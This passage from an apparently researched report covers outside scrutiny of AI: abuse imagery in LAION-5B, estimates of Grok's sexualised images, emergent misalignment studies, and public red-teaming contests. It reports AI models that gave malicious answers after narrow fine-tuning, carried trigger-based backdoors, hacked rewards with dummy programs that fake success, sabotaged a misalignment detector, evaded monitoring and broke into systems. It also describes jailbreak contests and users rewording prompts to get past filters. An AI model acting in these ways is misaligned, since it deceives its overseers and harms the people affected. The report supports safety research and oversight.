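LAION could not recall the copies that people had already downloaded. It asked those people to delete or clean their copies, and the new release gave them a safe way to do so, but nobody could check who complied.

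Cleaning the dataset did not change the models that had already been trained, and Thiel told Hendrix that "the majority of the harm is really in the models". Thiel estimated that people had built thousands of models on Stable Diffusion 1.5, many of them adapted to produce explicit pictures. In the preceding couple of months, Thiel had seen at least five cases in which people had apparently used such models to digitally undress schoolchildren or make explicit images of their classmates.

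Thiel's report recommended that websites stop distributing models that were based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and lacked safeguards. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reports that Runway, a company that had worked with Stability AI, removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face around the time LAION released the cleaned dataset. That was eight months after the recommendation, and Runway's reasons are unclear. Anyone who already had the model could keep using and sharing it.

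The investigation therefore led to a well-documented correction of the dataset, and probably to the removal of some abuse images from the web. Nobody measured how much abuse imagery people generated before and after the investigation, so it is unknown whether the investigation reduced that amount.

Stanford's scan was possible only because LAION had published its list. Thiel suspected that other image generators had the same problem to varying degrees, but their developers kept their training data secret. Fortune (2023) also noted that Stanford had scanned only LAION's dataset, so other public datasets might contain such images too. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection later found abuse images in another open dataset, available for download since June 2019, and had them removed.

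Developers have an unfortunate incentive to hide their training data, because publishing it risks a scandal. But when data is open, outsiders can find a problem before the next developer trains on it. In this case, the discovery came too late for Stable Diffusion, which had been public since August 2022.

### Counting Grok's pictures

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Users of X can mention it in a reply to someone's post, and it answers in public. In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking it to alter photographs of women, and sometimes children, to show them in bikinis, undressed or in sexual poses.

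Nobody needed special access to discover this, because the pictures appeared in public, often under the victim's own post. Copyleaks, which sells tools for detecting AI-generated content, published a warning at the end of December. Victims complained publicly, and Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in January over explicit fakes, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. PoliticsHome reported that the Internet Watch Foundation said it had found criminal imagery of girls aged 11 to 13 that appeared to come from Grok.

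The public did not know how many pictures there were, and it was difficult to find out on X. In December 2025 the European Commission had found that the company was breaking EU law by failing to give researchers effective access to public data, eucrim reports. Several groups still produced estimates of the number of pictures.

The first analysis came from AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates online platforms. For *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected about 20,000 images that Grok had posted between 25 December and 1 January, without selecting for content. Of these, 53 percent showed people in minimal clothing, and 81 percent of those people appeared to be women. Google's Gemini model classified 2 percent of the images as showing someone aged 18 or younger, though not necessarily in a sexualised way. AI Forensics' policy brief *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) adds that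 95 percent of the posts mentioning Grok were replies to other people's posts, which suggests that most users were not altering pictures of themselves.

Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher, watched the Grok account for 24 hours and counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour. Bloomberg published the count in *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

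The largest estimate came from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that X had sued in 2023 over earlier research. CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted between 29 December and 9 January. An AI model classified 12,995 of them, or 65 percent, as sexualised. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that this scales up to about 3 million sexualised images in total. CCDH estimated that about 23,000 of those 3 million showed children. Separately, The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) counted 4.4 million images in nine days and estimated that at least 41 percent, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

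### How far to trust the estimates

Sampling error is small for CCDH's main figure. With a random sample of 20,000 images, the 65 percent should be within about 0.7 percentage points of what CCDH would have got by classifying every image the same way, so the total should be within about 30,000 of 3 million. The figure for children is less certain because it is based on only about 100 images in the sample, and sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that there were "at least" 23,000 such images, but CCDH's number is a central estimate, so the true figure could be lower.

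Errors by the AI model could matter more. Red Hot Cyber reports that CCDH used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, with an accuracy of 95 percent on a measure called F1. If P is the share of flagged images that really are sexualised, and R is the share of sexualised images that the model flags, then:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The number of flagged images divided by the true number equals recall divided by precision (R/P). If the model flagged every sexualised image (R = 1), an F1 of 0.95 would mean that P was about 0.905, and the count would be about 10 percent too high. If every flagged image were sexualised (P = 1), the count would be about 10 percent too low. So if the accuracy figure is right for these images, the model's mistakes changed the estimate of 3 million by at most about 300,000. CCDH's staff also checked the images of children by hand, which removes false alarms but doesn't find children the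 model missed.

The definition of "sexualised" probably makes the biggest difference. The New York Times counted only women and described its estimate as conservative, while CCDH included men and children. Neither figure measures how many of the people had agreed to have their images altered.

The estimates are still close enough to be useful. CCDH's works out at about 11,400 images an hour, the newspaper's at 8,300 and Oh's at 6,700. The highest is less than twice the lowest, although the periods and definitions differed. The real number of sexualised images is very unlikely to have been small. All three estimates also left out anything people made privately in Grok's own app and website.

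### Who made X act

In January 2026, events followed in this order:

- 5 January: AI Forensics published its sample.
- 6 January: Copyleaks' *Follow-Up* (2026) reported that X seemed to be blocking some requests, but that users got around the blocks by rewording them.
- 7 January: Bloomberg published Oh's count.
- 9 January: X limited image editing to paying users.
- 12 January: Ofcom (2026), Britain's media regulator, opened a formal investigation, having demanded answers from X the week before.
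- 14 January: X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing. The Media Leader's *Ofcom investigation ‘remains ongoing’ as X claims to have restricted Grok use* understood that this applied to all users worldwide. X also promised to block the generation of such images in places where they are illegal.
- 20 January: AI Forensics published a second test.
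- 22 January: CCDH and The New York Times published their estimates.
- 26 January: the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a formal investigation into whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform.

The figure of 3 million can't have caused the restrictions, because X had announced them eight days before the figure was published. AI Forensics and Oh published in time to have some influence, but so did victims, reporters and the Internet Watch Foundation. Ofcom said it was responding to "widespread reports" and did not single out any estimate.

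The threat from regulators was probably the main reason X acted when it did. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, and in the worst cases it can ask a court to order internet providers to block a site. xAI showed little sign of minding bad publicity. The news agency AFP received the automated reply "Legacy Media Lies" when it asked about CCDH's findings, according to SpaceDaily.

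X would probably have restricted Grok in January even if no outside group had counted its images. The early counts made it harder to dismiss the complaints as a few ugly examples, and the later ones gave politicians a number to cite. The New York Times article, for instance, is among the records of a US House of Representatives hearing on 4 February. The counts helped, but less than Thiel's work, without which LAION-5B might have stayed online for years.

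### Whether the restrictions worked

AI Forensics repeated its measurement on 13 and 14 January. Its *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to below 10 percent. This is good evidence of a large improvement on X, because the same group measured the same thing both times.

Much of the fall must have had an earlier cause, because X made its main announcement on 14 January, when the second sample was nearly complete. The limit to paying users and the blocks that Copyleaks had noticed are plausible causes. X may also have switched on the new restrictions before announcing them, and some users may have lost interest.

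There was no proper comparison group. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* points out that abuse of ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana, which had basic safeguards, was far less visible than abuse of Grok. The safeguards probably helped, but those products also don't post images publicly under a stranger's photograph, so similar abuse there would be harder to see.

Not all of Grok improved. AI Forensics, working with the magazine Wired, found that Grok's website and app could still produce far more explicit images than Grok on X. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that the app still undressed real people after 14 January. As with face analysis, the clearest improvement was in the part of the product that outsiders had publicly measured.

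Later checks also found problems. In June, months after xAI's pledge, IBTimes UK reported that Grok was still hosting sexualised fakes of famous women. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), published in October, cites findings by Reuters that Grok still made sexualised images of people when users explicitly said the subjects had not consented. These checks show that the safeguards could fail, but not how often they did.

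### The cases in late 2026

By early December 2026 neither Ofcom nor the European Commission had decided whether X broke the law over Grok.

Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service because of how Britain's Online Safety Act treats chatbots. It could investigate X, and Digital Policy Alert (2026) records that Ofcom planned its own tests of X and Grok for February and March, using accounts it controlled.

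In October, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reported that accounts without a verified age had sometimes been able to see pornography on X. Ofcom found the flaw by using its legal powers to demand information, and X fixed it immediately. The flaw was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had started the investigation. Ofcom then narrowed the investigation to illegal content, on which it had not yet issued even provisional findings.

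Vergnolle, a legal scholar who studied X's conduct under the EU's Digital Services Act, found that X's failure began well before January. The act requires large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year, but none of X's three reports assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child abuse material on X a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

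An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect the week Vergnolle's article appeared. Vergnolle doubts a new rule will help much if regulators don't enforce the old ones.

Anyone allowed to try Grok's image editing before its release could have found the problem in minutes by asking for the kind of picture users later requested. Outsiders could start measuring it only after the pictures were public and the people in them had been harmed. Vergnolle notes accusations that xAI trained Grok on child abuse material. The accusations are the subject of a lawsuit that The Guardian covered in September. Outsiders can't check them the way Thiel checked LAION-5B, because xAI has not published Grok's training data.

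## The discovery of emergent misalignment by outside researchers

In the earlier cases, outsiders found faults in released products and datasets. In February 2025 a team of mostly academic and non-profit researchers reported a side effect of training. After they trained a language model to write insecure code, it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. OpenAI published a follow-up study four months later, and Anthropic published a related one before the end of the year. The case is therefore a good test of what happens when developers take an outside discovery seriously.

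### Training a model on insecure code

Companies specialise a general model by fine-tuning it, usually on examples that pair requests with the responses they want. OpenAI sold fine-tuning as an online service, so customers could fine-tune its GPT-4o model without receiving the weights. A customer who supplied only computer code would expect fine-tuning to change little except the model's coding.

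Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with programming, each paired with code that had a security hole and no comment or warning (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, 2026). In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also lets every user of the computer alter the copy. After this training, the model answered new requests with insecure code more than 80 percent of the time.

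The researchers then repeatedly asked the model eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A separate copy of GPT-4o scored each answer for harmfulness, and the researchers discarded incoherent answers. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers 20 percent of the time, and the original model never did. Some answers suggested hiring a hitman to get rid of a husband the user was tired of, or taking expired medicines to relieve boredom. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment. The rate was about 50 percent in the newer GPT-4.1 and in the single digits in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model from Alibaba.

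Three control experiments ruled out simpler explanations:

- Fine-tuning on code might damage a model whatever the code is like. But models trained on secure answers to programming requests did not become misaligned in this way.
- The training might just have removed the model's refusals. But models trained to comply with harmful requests did not show the same broad hostility, and the insecure-code models typically still refused such requests.
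- The insecure code might be harmful in itself. But when the user in each example explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance for teaching, the same code did not have a similar effect.

Betley and colleagues concluded that the misalignment depended on the intent the examples implied. Secretly adding a security hole to someone's program is malicious, unlike providing one on request.

Further experiments suggested that the problem could be hard to spot. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 14,927 number sequences generated by a model that had been told to be evil, leaving that instruction out of the training data. The sequences often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers, mostly when questions were formatted like the training data. In another experiment, a model misbehaved only when the request contained a trigger, such as a particular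 word, so a tester who didn't know the trigger could miss the problem.

### The team and its access

Jan Betley of Truthful AI, a research group in Berkeley, and Anna Sztyber-Betley of the Warsaw University of Technology first observed emergent misalignment. Their co-authors worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk in London and at several universities, including Stanford and Toronto. One was at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. None listed a frontier developer as an employer.

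The foundation Open Philanthropy supported Betley and the project's supervisor, Owain Evans, with a grant, but the team still had ties to the companies. OpenAI provided free computing credits through a programme for researchers, and an audience at Anthropic gave feedback. The credits don't seem to have softened the findings, which exposed a weakness in OpenAI's own models. But the researchers also depended on OpenAI for access, since only OpenAI could offer fine-tuning of GPT-4o.

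OpenAI closed its fine-tuning service to new organisations in May 2026. It will stop accepting new jobs from existing customers on 6 January 2027, and will retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from its API eight days later. After that, outsiders will generally not be able to repeat the experiment on the models that showed the effect most strongly. They can still use Qwen, whose weights are public. But if the team had been limited to Qwen in 2025, it would have seen a much weaker effect and might have paid it less attention.

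### OpenAI's search for a cause

OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) credits outside researchers with the discovery and summarises the company's experiments. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), describes those experiments in full.

They first showed that the effect wasn't limited to code. They generated sets of 6,000 questions on each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. Training GPT-4o on incorrect answers in any of these subjects made it broadly misaligned, but training on correct answers did not. After training on bad car maintenance advice, for example, the model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

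The effect also appeared under reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and receives only a score for each. Because a score contains far less information than a written example, Wang and colleagues suspected that the model already had some internal representation of bad behaviour, which training merely strengthened.

To find it, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into features. Each feature is a direction in the space of possible activity, and many correspond to a concept that people can recognise. The search had four steps:

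1. Give the original and fine-tuned models the same questions, and measure how much the average activity of each of 2.1 million features changed.
2. Keep the 1,000 most promising features, based on how much their activity rose.
3. Strengthen or weaken these features artificially, and see which ones change the model's behaviour.
4. Read the texts that most activate the ten most influential features, to work out what each one represents.

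For the third step, they added a multiple of the feature's direction to the activity in a middle layer of the model:

h′ = h + αd

Here h is the original activity, d is the feature's direction and α is the strength of the intervention. With the most influential feature, a positive α made the original GPT-4o misaligned. A negative α suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models, almost completely in the one trained on insecure code and less so in one trained on bad legal advice. The texts that activated this feature most were quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a war criminal and a fictional villain, so Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. They argue that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give such answers, along with the rest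 of their behaviour.

Monitoring the toxic persona feature might help catch misalignment early. When 5 percent of the fine-tuning data was bad, the feature was already substantially more active, although the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. Misalignment appeared when the bad share reached 25 percent for health advice or 75 percent for code.

The effect was also easy to reverse. Further training on about 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all the misaligned answers, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5 percent. But on a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours did not fully return to their original levels. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their search was relatively easy because Betley's team had already identified the misbehaviour and written questions that revealed it.

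Outsiders have since tested OpenAI's explanation on models that anyone can examine. A team based at the University of Bonn found similar features in four open-weight models (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*). Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time. When the team searched a million web documents for text linked to these features, it found recurring stories about villains and domination.

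Researchers still disagree about what causes emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes two alternatives to the persona explanation, one based on the intent implied by the data and the other on properties of the training process.

### Anthropic's study of reward hacking

Few developers would deliberately train a model on insecure code. A more realistic worry is reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task without doing what its designers intended. For example, a model asked to write a program that passes certain tests might write one that exits immediately and reports success.

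In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether learning to cheat like this could also cause broad misalignment. *Some Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes the method. Anthropic told a model about several hacks, either in its instructions or through extra training on invented documents, such as fake news articles. It then trained the model with reinforcement learning on coding tasks where the hacks worked. The tasks came from the company's real training process, so the set-up was closer to normal development than Betley's.

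The model learned to hack and became misaligned on all of Anthropic's tests, including those for sabotage and cooperation with malicious users. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the model deliberately wrote a weak version of a tool for detecting misalignment. Standard safety training made the model behave well in conversation, but it stayed misaligned when programming.

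Three measures helped: preventing the hacking, making safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that hacking is acceptable. With inoculation prompting, the model still learns to hack, but the misalignment doesn't spread to other behaviour. Anthropic reported that a mild instruction worked as well as an open invitation to cheat. In the mild version, Anthropic told the model that the request was unusual and that it only needed to make the grading script pass.

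This closely resembles Betley's third control, in which insecure code did not cause misalignment when the user had asked for it. Anthropic also credits Daniel Tan, a co-author of the original study, and his colleagues with proposing the technique's name and showing, in concurrent work, that it can prevent emergent misalignment. So outside researchers contributed to the remedy as well as discovering the problem. But Anthropic found it hard to predict which prompts would work best, and longer training sometimes weakened the effect.

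### How common the effect is

Replications broadly agree that the effect is real but disagree about how often it occurs. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o, but when they repeated the training with different random starting points, only two of 12 open-weight models became misaligned consistently. An earlier study by Dickson, summarised in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), found rates well under 1 percent in open-weight models. Dickson also found that misalignment still rose above its original level when the prompts in the training data explicitly requested insecure code. This weakens the control that the explanation from intent largely relies on.

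Differences in training data probably account for some of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues found that insecure code had a weaker effect than bad advice. They also cite Turner and colleagues, who trained a model with only 14 billion parameters on bad advice and got misaligned answers 40 percent of the time. Model size matters too. Schreiber and Goldstein, like Betley's team, found that larger models tended to be more susceptible, so low rates of misalignment in small open models are only weak evidence that the rates would be low in the largest commercial ones.

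Researchers also disagree about whether developers can avoid the problem by stopping training sooner. Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment emerges late, after the model has nearly mastered its narrow task. In 67 percent of cases in their medical experiments, stopping early prevented the training from making the model more generally untruthful. In Betley's experiments with Qwen, the model was still getting better at its task when misalignment began to grow, so stopping early would have left it worse at that task. Both results could be right for the models and data that each team used.

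*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial properties of the training data, so some of what earlier studies measured might reflect how researchers built their datasets. This is a good reason not to treat 20 percent as a general estimate, but it doesn't explain away the large difference between Betley's fine-tuned models and their controls.

### Relevance to ordinary training

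Most of these experiments used artificial data that was bad throughout. When Wang and colleagues trained models on data written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the model had become slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned to begin with. A company would also have to overlook a lot of bad data to reach the levels in their mixing experiments, such as 1,500 examples in a set of 6,000 (25 percent). But they warn that an attacker who poisons the data may need much less.

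The evidence on reward hacking is more relevant to frontier developers, but it is mixed. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce Anthropic's study with open models and tools. Most of their models learned to hack, but misalignment was inconsistent and mostly low. In the prompted experiments, the misalignment rate averaged across the tests was between 4 and 6.4 percent in the worst runs. But one small model that had learned about the hacks from invented documents framed a colleague up to 65 percent of the time in a single test.

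The documents may have contributed. In two of the four models, training on them raised misalignment before any reinforcement learning, which Anthropic had not seen in its own model. Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment*, left the documents out and let two open-weight models discover hacks on their own. One learned to replace a basic system program with a dummy that always reported success, and often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. Yet neither model became more misaligned on Anthropic's tests. Fine-tuning on insecure code could still make both misaligned, so they weren't simply immune.

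Anthropic's later work points to a narrower danger. For *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, the company trained a large model on 80 tasks from its real training process that it knew were hackable. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks and tried to evade monitoring when this could earn it a reward, but it stayed aligned when it was not obviously being graded. OpenAI's 2025 experiment with reward hacking similarly found more deception and sabotage of oversight but no broad misalignment. A model that breaks rules only to get a better score is still dangerous, and ordinary training seems more likely to produce this kind of model than the cartoonishly villainous kind seen in the first experiments.

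### Use in released models

Anthropic went furthest in applying the findings. When it published its study, it wrote that it had already started using inoculation prompting to train Claude, the model it sells. Most outside research doesn't lead to a change like this in a production process. But Anthropic hasn't published a comparison of Claude trained with and without the technique, so the benefit to users is unknown.

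OpenAI's 2025 publications propose an early-warning system based on internal features, but do not report using one on released models. The company has, however, used the outsiders' questions. In a comment on Yudelson and Ivanov's post, a contributor to OpenAI's alignment blog quoted a passage about running the questions on a model that OpenAI was studying, and the model gave no misaligned answers. In 2025, the questions had also helped reveal that a version of GPT-4o without safety training, which OpenAI used for internal tests, sometimes recommended suicide to vulnerable users who hadn't asked about it. The company had not known this. OpenAI has since studied the reverse of emergent misalignment too. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, investigates whether rewarding good behaviour in some situations improves behaviour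 more widely.

Anthropic did some related safety testing itself. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 reported tests for reward hacking in May of that year, well before the company published its study.

Serious misalignment also continued after Anthropic adopted inoculation prompting. In September 2026, after Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment that severe. In response to its own incidents, the company added new tests, including a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution, and renewed its efforts to fix or remove training tasks that reward misbehaviour. Inoculation prompting might still have made the models safer, but there is no public evidence either way.

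### Whether the companies would have found it first

The companies had everything they needed to make this discovery. OpenAI ran the fine-tuning service, and Betley's team adapted its coding tasks from a 2024 study led by Anthropic. Anthropic's researchers had been studying how models learn to tamper with their rewards since at least 2024, so they might well have found the reward-hacking version of the problem on their own.

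But the result was hard to anticipate. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict it. Researchers with the right tools could still miss it if they didn't think to ask a model trained on code about its philosophy of life. The outside researchers therefore probably sped up the discovery, though nobody can say by how much.

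Publication may have mattered more than speed. Betley's team released its data and code, which let researchers in Bonn and elsewhere test and dispute the finding. A company that noticed the same effect could have repaired its own model and told nobody. Unpublished work is common in this area. For example, one commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post wrote that several private, unpublished attempts to produce emergent misalignment through reward hacking had failed.

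## Public red-teaming contests and bug bounties

Unlike Betley's small team of experts, public red-teaming contests involve hundreds or thousands of people, who deliberately try to make AI models misbehave in order to find their flaws. Several organisations have run such contests since 2023. Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for flaws they report, had already drawn large numbers of people to test ordinary software. Organisers of both hope that many varied testers will find more flaws than a few experts would.

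### The DEF CON contest

In August 2023, 2,244 people tested chatbots in a contest at DEF CON, a yearly hacking conference in Las Vegas. AI Village, which runs DEF CON's AI security events, organised the contest with the non-profits SeedAI and Humane Intelligence. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, the models came from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI.

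The contest nearly didn't happen. According to AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, a few developers had shown interest before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Then thousands of people began posting ChatGPT's failures online, and the companies' lawyers and press officers assumed the organisers would do the same. By the end of January, the organisers had decided to cancel. A successful trial with students in March and support from the White House science office brought the developers back. In the negotiations, the organisers agreed to hide which model was which and to wait six months before disclosing the findings.

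Contestants chose from 21 tasks, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number or to make a false claim about a political event. When they thought they had succeeded, they submitted the conversation for grading. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, report 17,469 conversations and 6,384 submissions, of which graders accepted 2,702 (15.5 percent of the conversations and 42 percent of the submissions).

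The success rate varied a lot between tasks. ITPro Today reports that graders accepted 76 percent of submissions showing faulty arithmetic, 61 percent of those showing invented geography and 45 percent of those showing false legal information. Only 20 percent of attempts to make a chatbot excuse human rights violations passed. These figures don't measure how often chatbots make such mistakes, because contestants were trying to cause them and submitted only the conversations they thought had worked.

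OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the summary of the organisers' report, whose most useful finding was that the most successful approaches were hard to tell apart from normal use. A person who sincerely believes something false can therefore lead a chatbot to confirm it without meaning to. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, who co-wrote the report, suggested that companies and regulators should worry less about elaborate hacks and more about this risk.

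It is much harder to tell whether the crowd found more flaws than a few experts would have, because the published totals count accepted submissions, many of which may exploit the same flaw. The top three contestants had 58 accepted submissions between them, about 2 percent of the total, so nearly all came from other people. But the winner had 21, the same as the number of tasks, so one skilled person may have completed every task in a weekend.

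No professional team attempted the same tasks for comparison, either. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) examined six exercises, five run by developers and one at DEF CON, and noted that industry teams do not disclose all their methods. So outsiders can't easily look up what the companies' own testers had already found.

The results appeared in April 2024, almost eight months after the contest. Employees of Cohere and Google, whose models were tested in the contest, helped write the report, and all the partners saw it before publication. The organisers released the conversations so that developers could use them as a benchmark. But the data didn't identify which developer's model gave each answer, and the models weren't comparable anyway, because some companies had supplied research models with little safety training and others systems with extra safety filters.

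It is hard to trace what developers did with the findings. The organisers' retrospective describes the negotiations, grading and network failures in detail, but it doesn't mention any repairs to the models. Hiding the models' names probably persuaded some companies to take part. But it also kept customers from learning whose chatbot had done badly, which removed the kind of pressure Buolamwini and Gebru had created by naming the face analysis companies.

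DEF CON repeated the exercise in 2024. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024) describes the new version as less flashy and more procedural, since it simulated a realistic evaluation instead of collecting one-off prompts.

### Testing in nine Asian countries

At a trial event at Howard University before DEF CON, one of the organisers lacked the cultural background to grade several submissions. A developer's red team has the same problem when the model it tests answers people in dozens of languages. In November and December 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and Humane Intelligence ran a contest to address this.

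IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes a contest in which 54 people from nine countries met in Singapore to test four AI models for cultural stereotypes. Most were specialists in language, society or culture, not AI. The models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama, Cohere's Aya and SEA-LION, which AI Singapore developed for Southeast Asian languages. Participants had to behave like ordinary users and avoid hacking. They could send at most three prompts per attempt, and earned the most points if they succeeded with a single prompt.

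The specialists first decided what to look for. IMDA took its starting list of biases from BBQ, a common benchmark built around social biases in the English-speaking United States. Indian participants added caste, which BBQ does not cover, and Vietnamese participants pointed out that age bias in their country tends to favour the old over the young. During the contest, a model accepted a false and insulting explanation of a Thai idiom that actually describes someone clever or experienced. A tester who didn't speak Thai would have had no reason to object. This is fairly direct evidence for the value of diversity among testers, because their backgrounds determined which flaws they could recognise.

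Participants flagged 2,209 responses as biased, and graders agreed on 1,335 of them. The graders accepted 49 percent of the flagged responses in English and 67 percent in the regional languages. IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, but warns that the testers' fluency affected the result. IMDA's staff scored the English answers and each country's own annotator scored the rest, so more lenient grading in the regional languages could have produced some of the gap even if the models had behaved identically. Safeguards may well be weaker in Thai than in English, but the contest doesn't measure by how much.

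Some of the accepted examples are also doubtful. Several prompts forced the model to choose between two groups, and IMDA suspected that the model may simply have picked the first one named. Annotators found it hard to sort borderline answers into "harmful" and "not harmful", and IMDA called annotation the most difficult part of the project.

A second round was held online in December, with 308 participants from seven countries. They flagged 3,104 responses, of which graders accepted 1,887, or about six per person. The specialists in Singapore had averaged 25 to 30 each in half a day. The comparison is imperfect because the specialists had training and a fixed time to work, while online participants joined when they liked. Still, it suggests that well-chosen, well-prepared testers are several times as productive as a larger, looser group, and that choosing people for their different knowledge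 may matter more than having many of them.

IMDA's report recommends that developers improve their training data and testing, but doesn't record any changes they made. IMDA planned to turn the results into benchmarks, which would let anyone check later models. Its next contest, with over 80 participants from 14 countries, tested whether AI applications leak data (IMDA, *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*, 2026), so it didn't retest for the stereotypes found in 2024.

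### Almost two million attacks on AI agents

The largest of these contests tested agents, which are models that can use tools and take actions for a user. The security company Gray Swan ran it with the UK AI Security Institute from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated settings, such as a medical records system or a shopping assistant. The sponsors included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the prizes totaled $171,800. An AI system judged the attempts first, and contestants could appeal to human experts.

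The contestants made about 1.8 million attempts to get an agent to break its rules, and more than 62,000 (about 3.4 percent) succeeded. The organisers' main measure was the share of user sessions that ended in a violation, which was 12.7 percent. On either measure the agents usually resisted. But an attacker needs only one success, and every model failed repeatedly on every type of forbidden behaviour.

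Gray Swan then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including two that hadn't been in the contest. With one attempt per behaviour, the attacks worked on 20 to 60 percent of behaviours, depending on the model. With 10 to 100 attempts, they worked on nearly all behaviours for most models. More capable models weren't consistently harder to attack. Attacks that beat the most robust models tended to beat the weaker ones too. In separate research with Gray Swan, NIST found that attacks that beat weaker models didn't tend to beat the more robust ones.

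The crowd produced a large collection of different attacks, at under $3 in prize money per success. A few patient experts could surely have shown that every model was vulnerable, but a small team could hardly have made the comparisons between models that this collection supported. The collection also revealed weaknesses shared by several companies' models. A company testing only its own model could have found one of these weaknesses without learning that its rivals needed to know about it.

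The 62,000 successes include many variations on a few ideas, because contestants saw quickly whether an attempt had worked and could refine it. OpenAI's o3 model was added after contestants had already practiced for weeks, which may have made it look weaker than it was.

### When more testers help

How much a crowd adds depends on how hard the flaw is to find. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports on a ten-day contest in which 217 active players attempted 11 tasks. About 98 percent solved the first task and 34 percent solved the last.

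Suppose each tester has the same chance q of finding a flaw, and the testers work independently. The chance that at least one of n testers finds it is:

P(found) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

When q is 0.34, as in the contest's last task, ten testers would find the flaw about 98 percent of the time, and hundreds more would add almost nothing. But if only one tester in a thousand would notice a flaw, ten testers have a 1 percent chance of finding it and 2,000 have an 86 percent chance. So crowds are most useful for finding rare flaws, and contests that report only total successes mostly measure the common ones. The formula overestimates these chances because real testers' misses are correlated.

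Supporters of diverse groups often cite a stronger result. Lu Hong and Scott Page published it in 2004, in a paper titled *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. In their model, agents search a finite set of solutions for the best one. Each agent starts from some solution and stops when it can't find a better one. In a group, one agent passes its result to another until nobody can improve it. The theorem assumes four things:

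1. Agents never exchange a solution for a worse one, and they stay at the best solution if they start there.
2. No agent reaches the best solution from every starting point.
3. For every solution except the best, some agent in the pool can improve it.
4. One type of agent has a higher average result than all the others.

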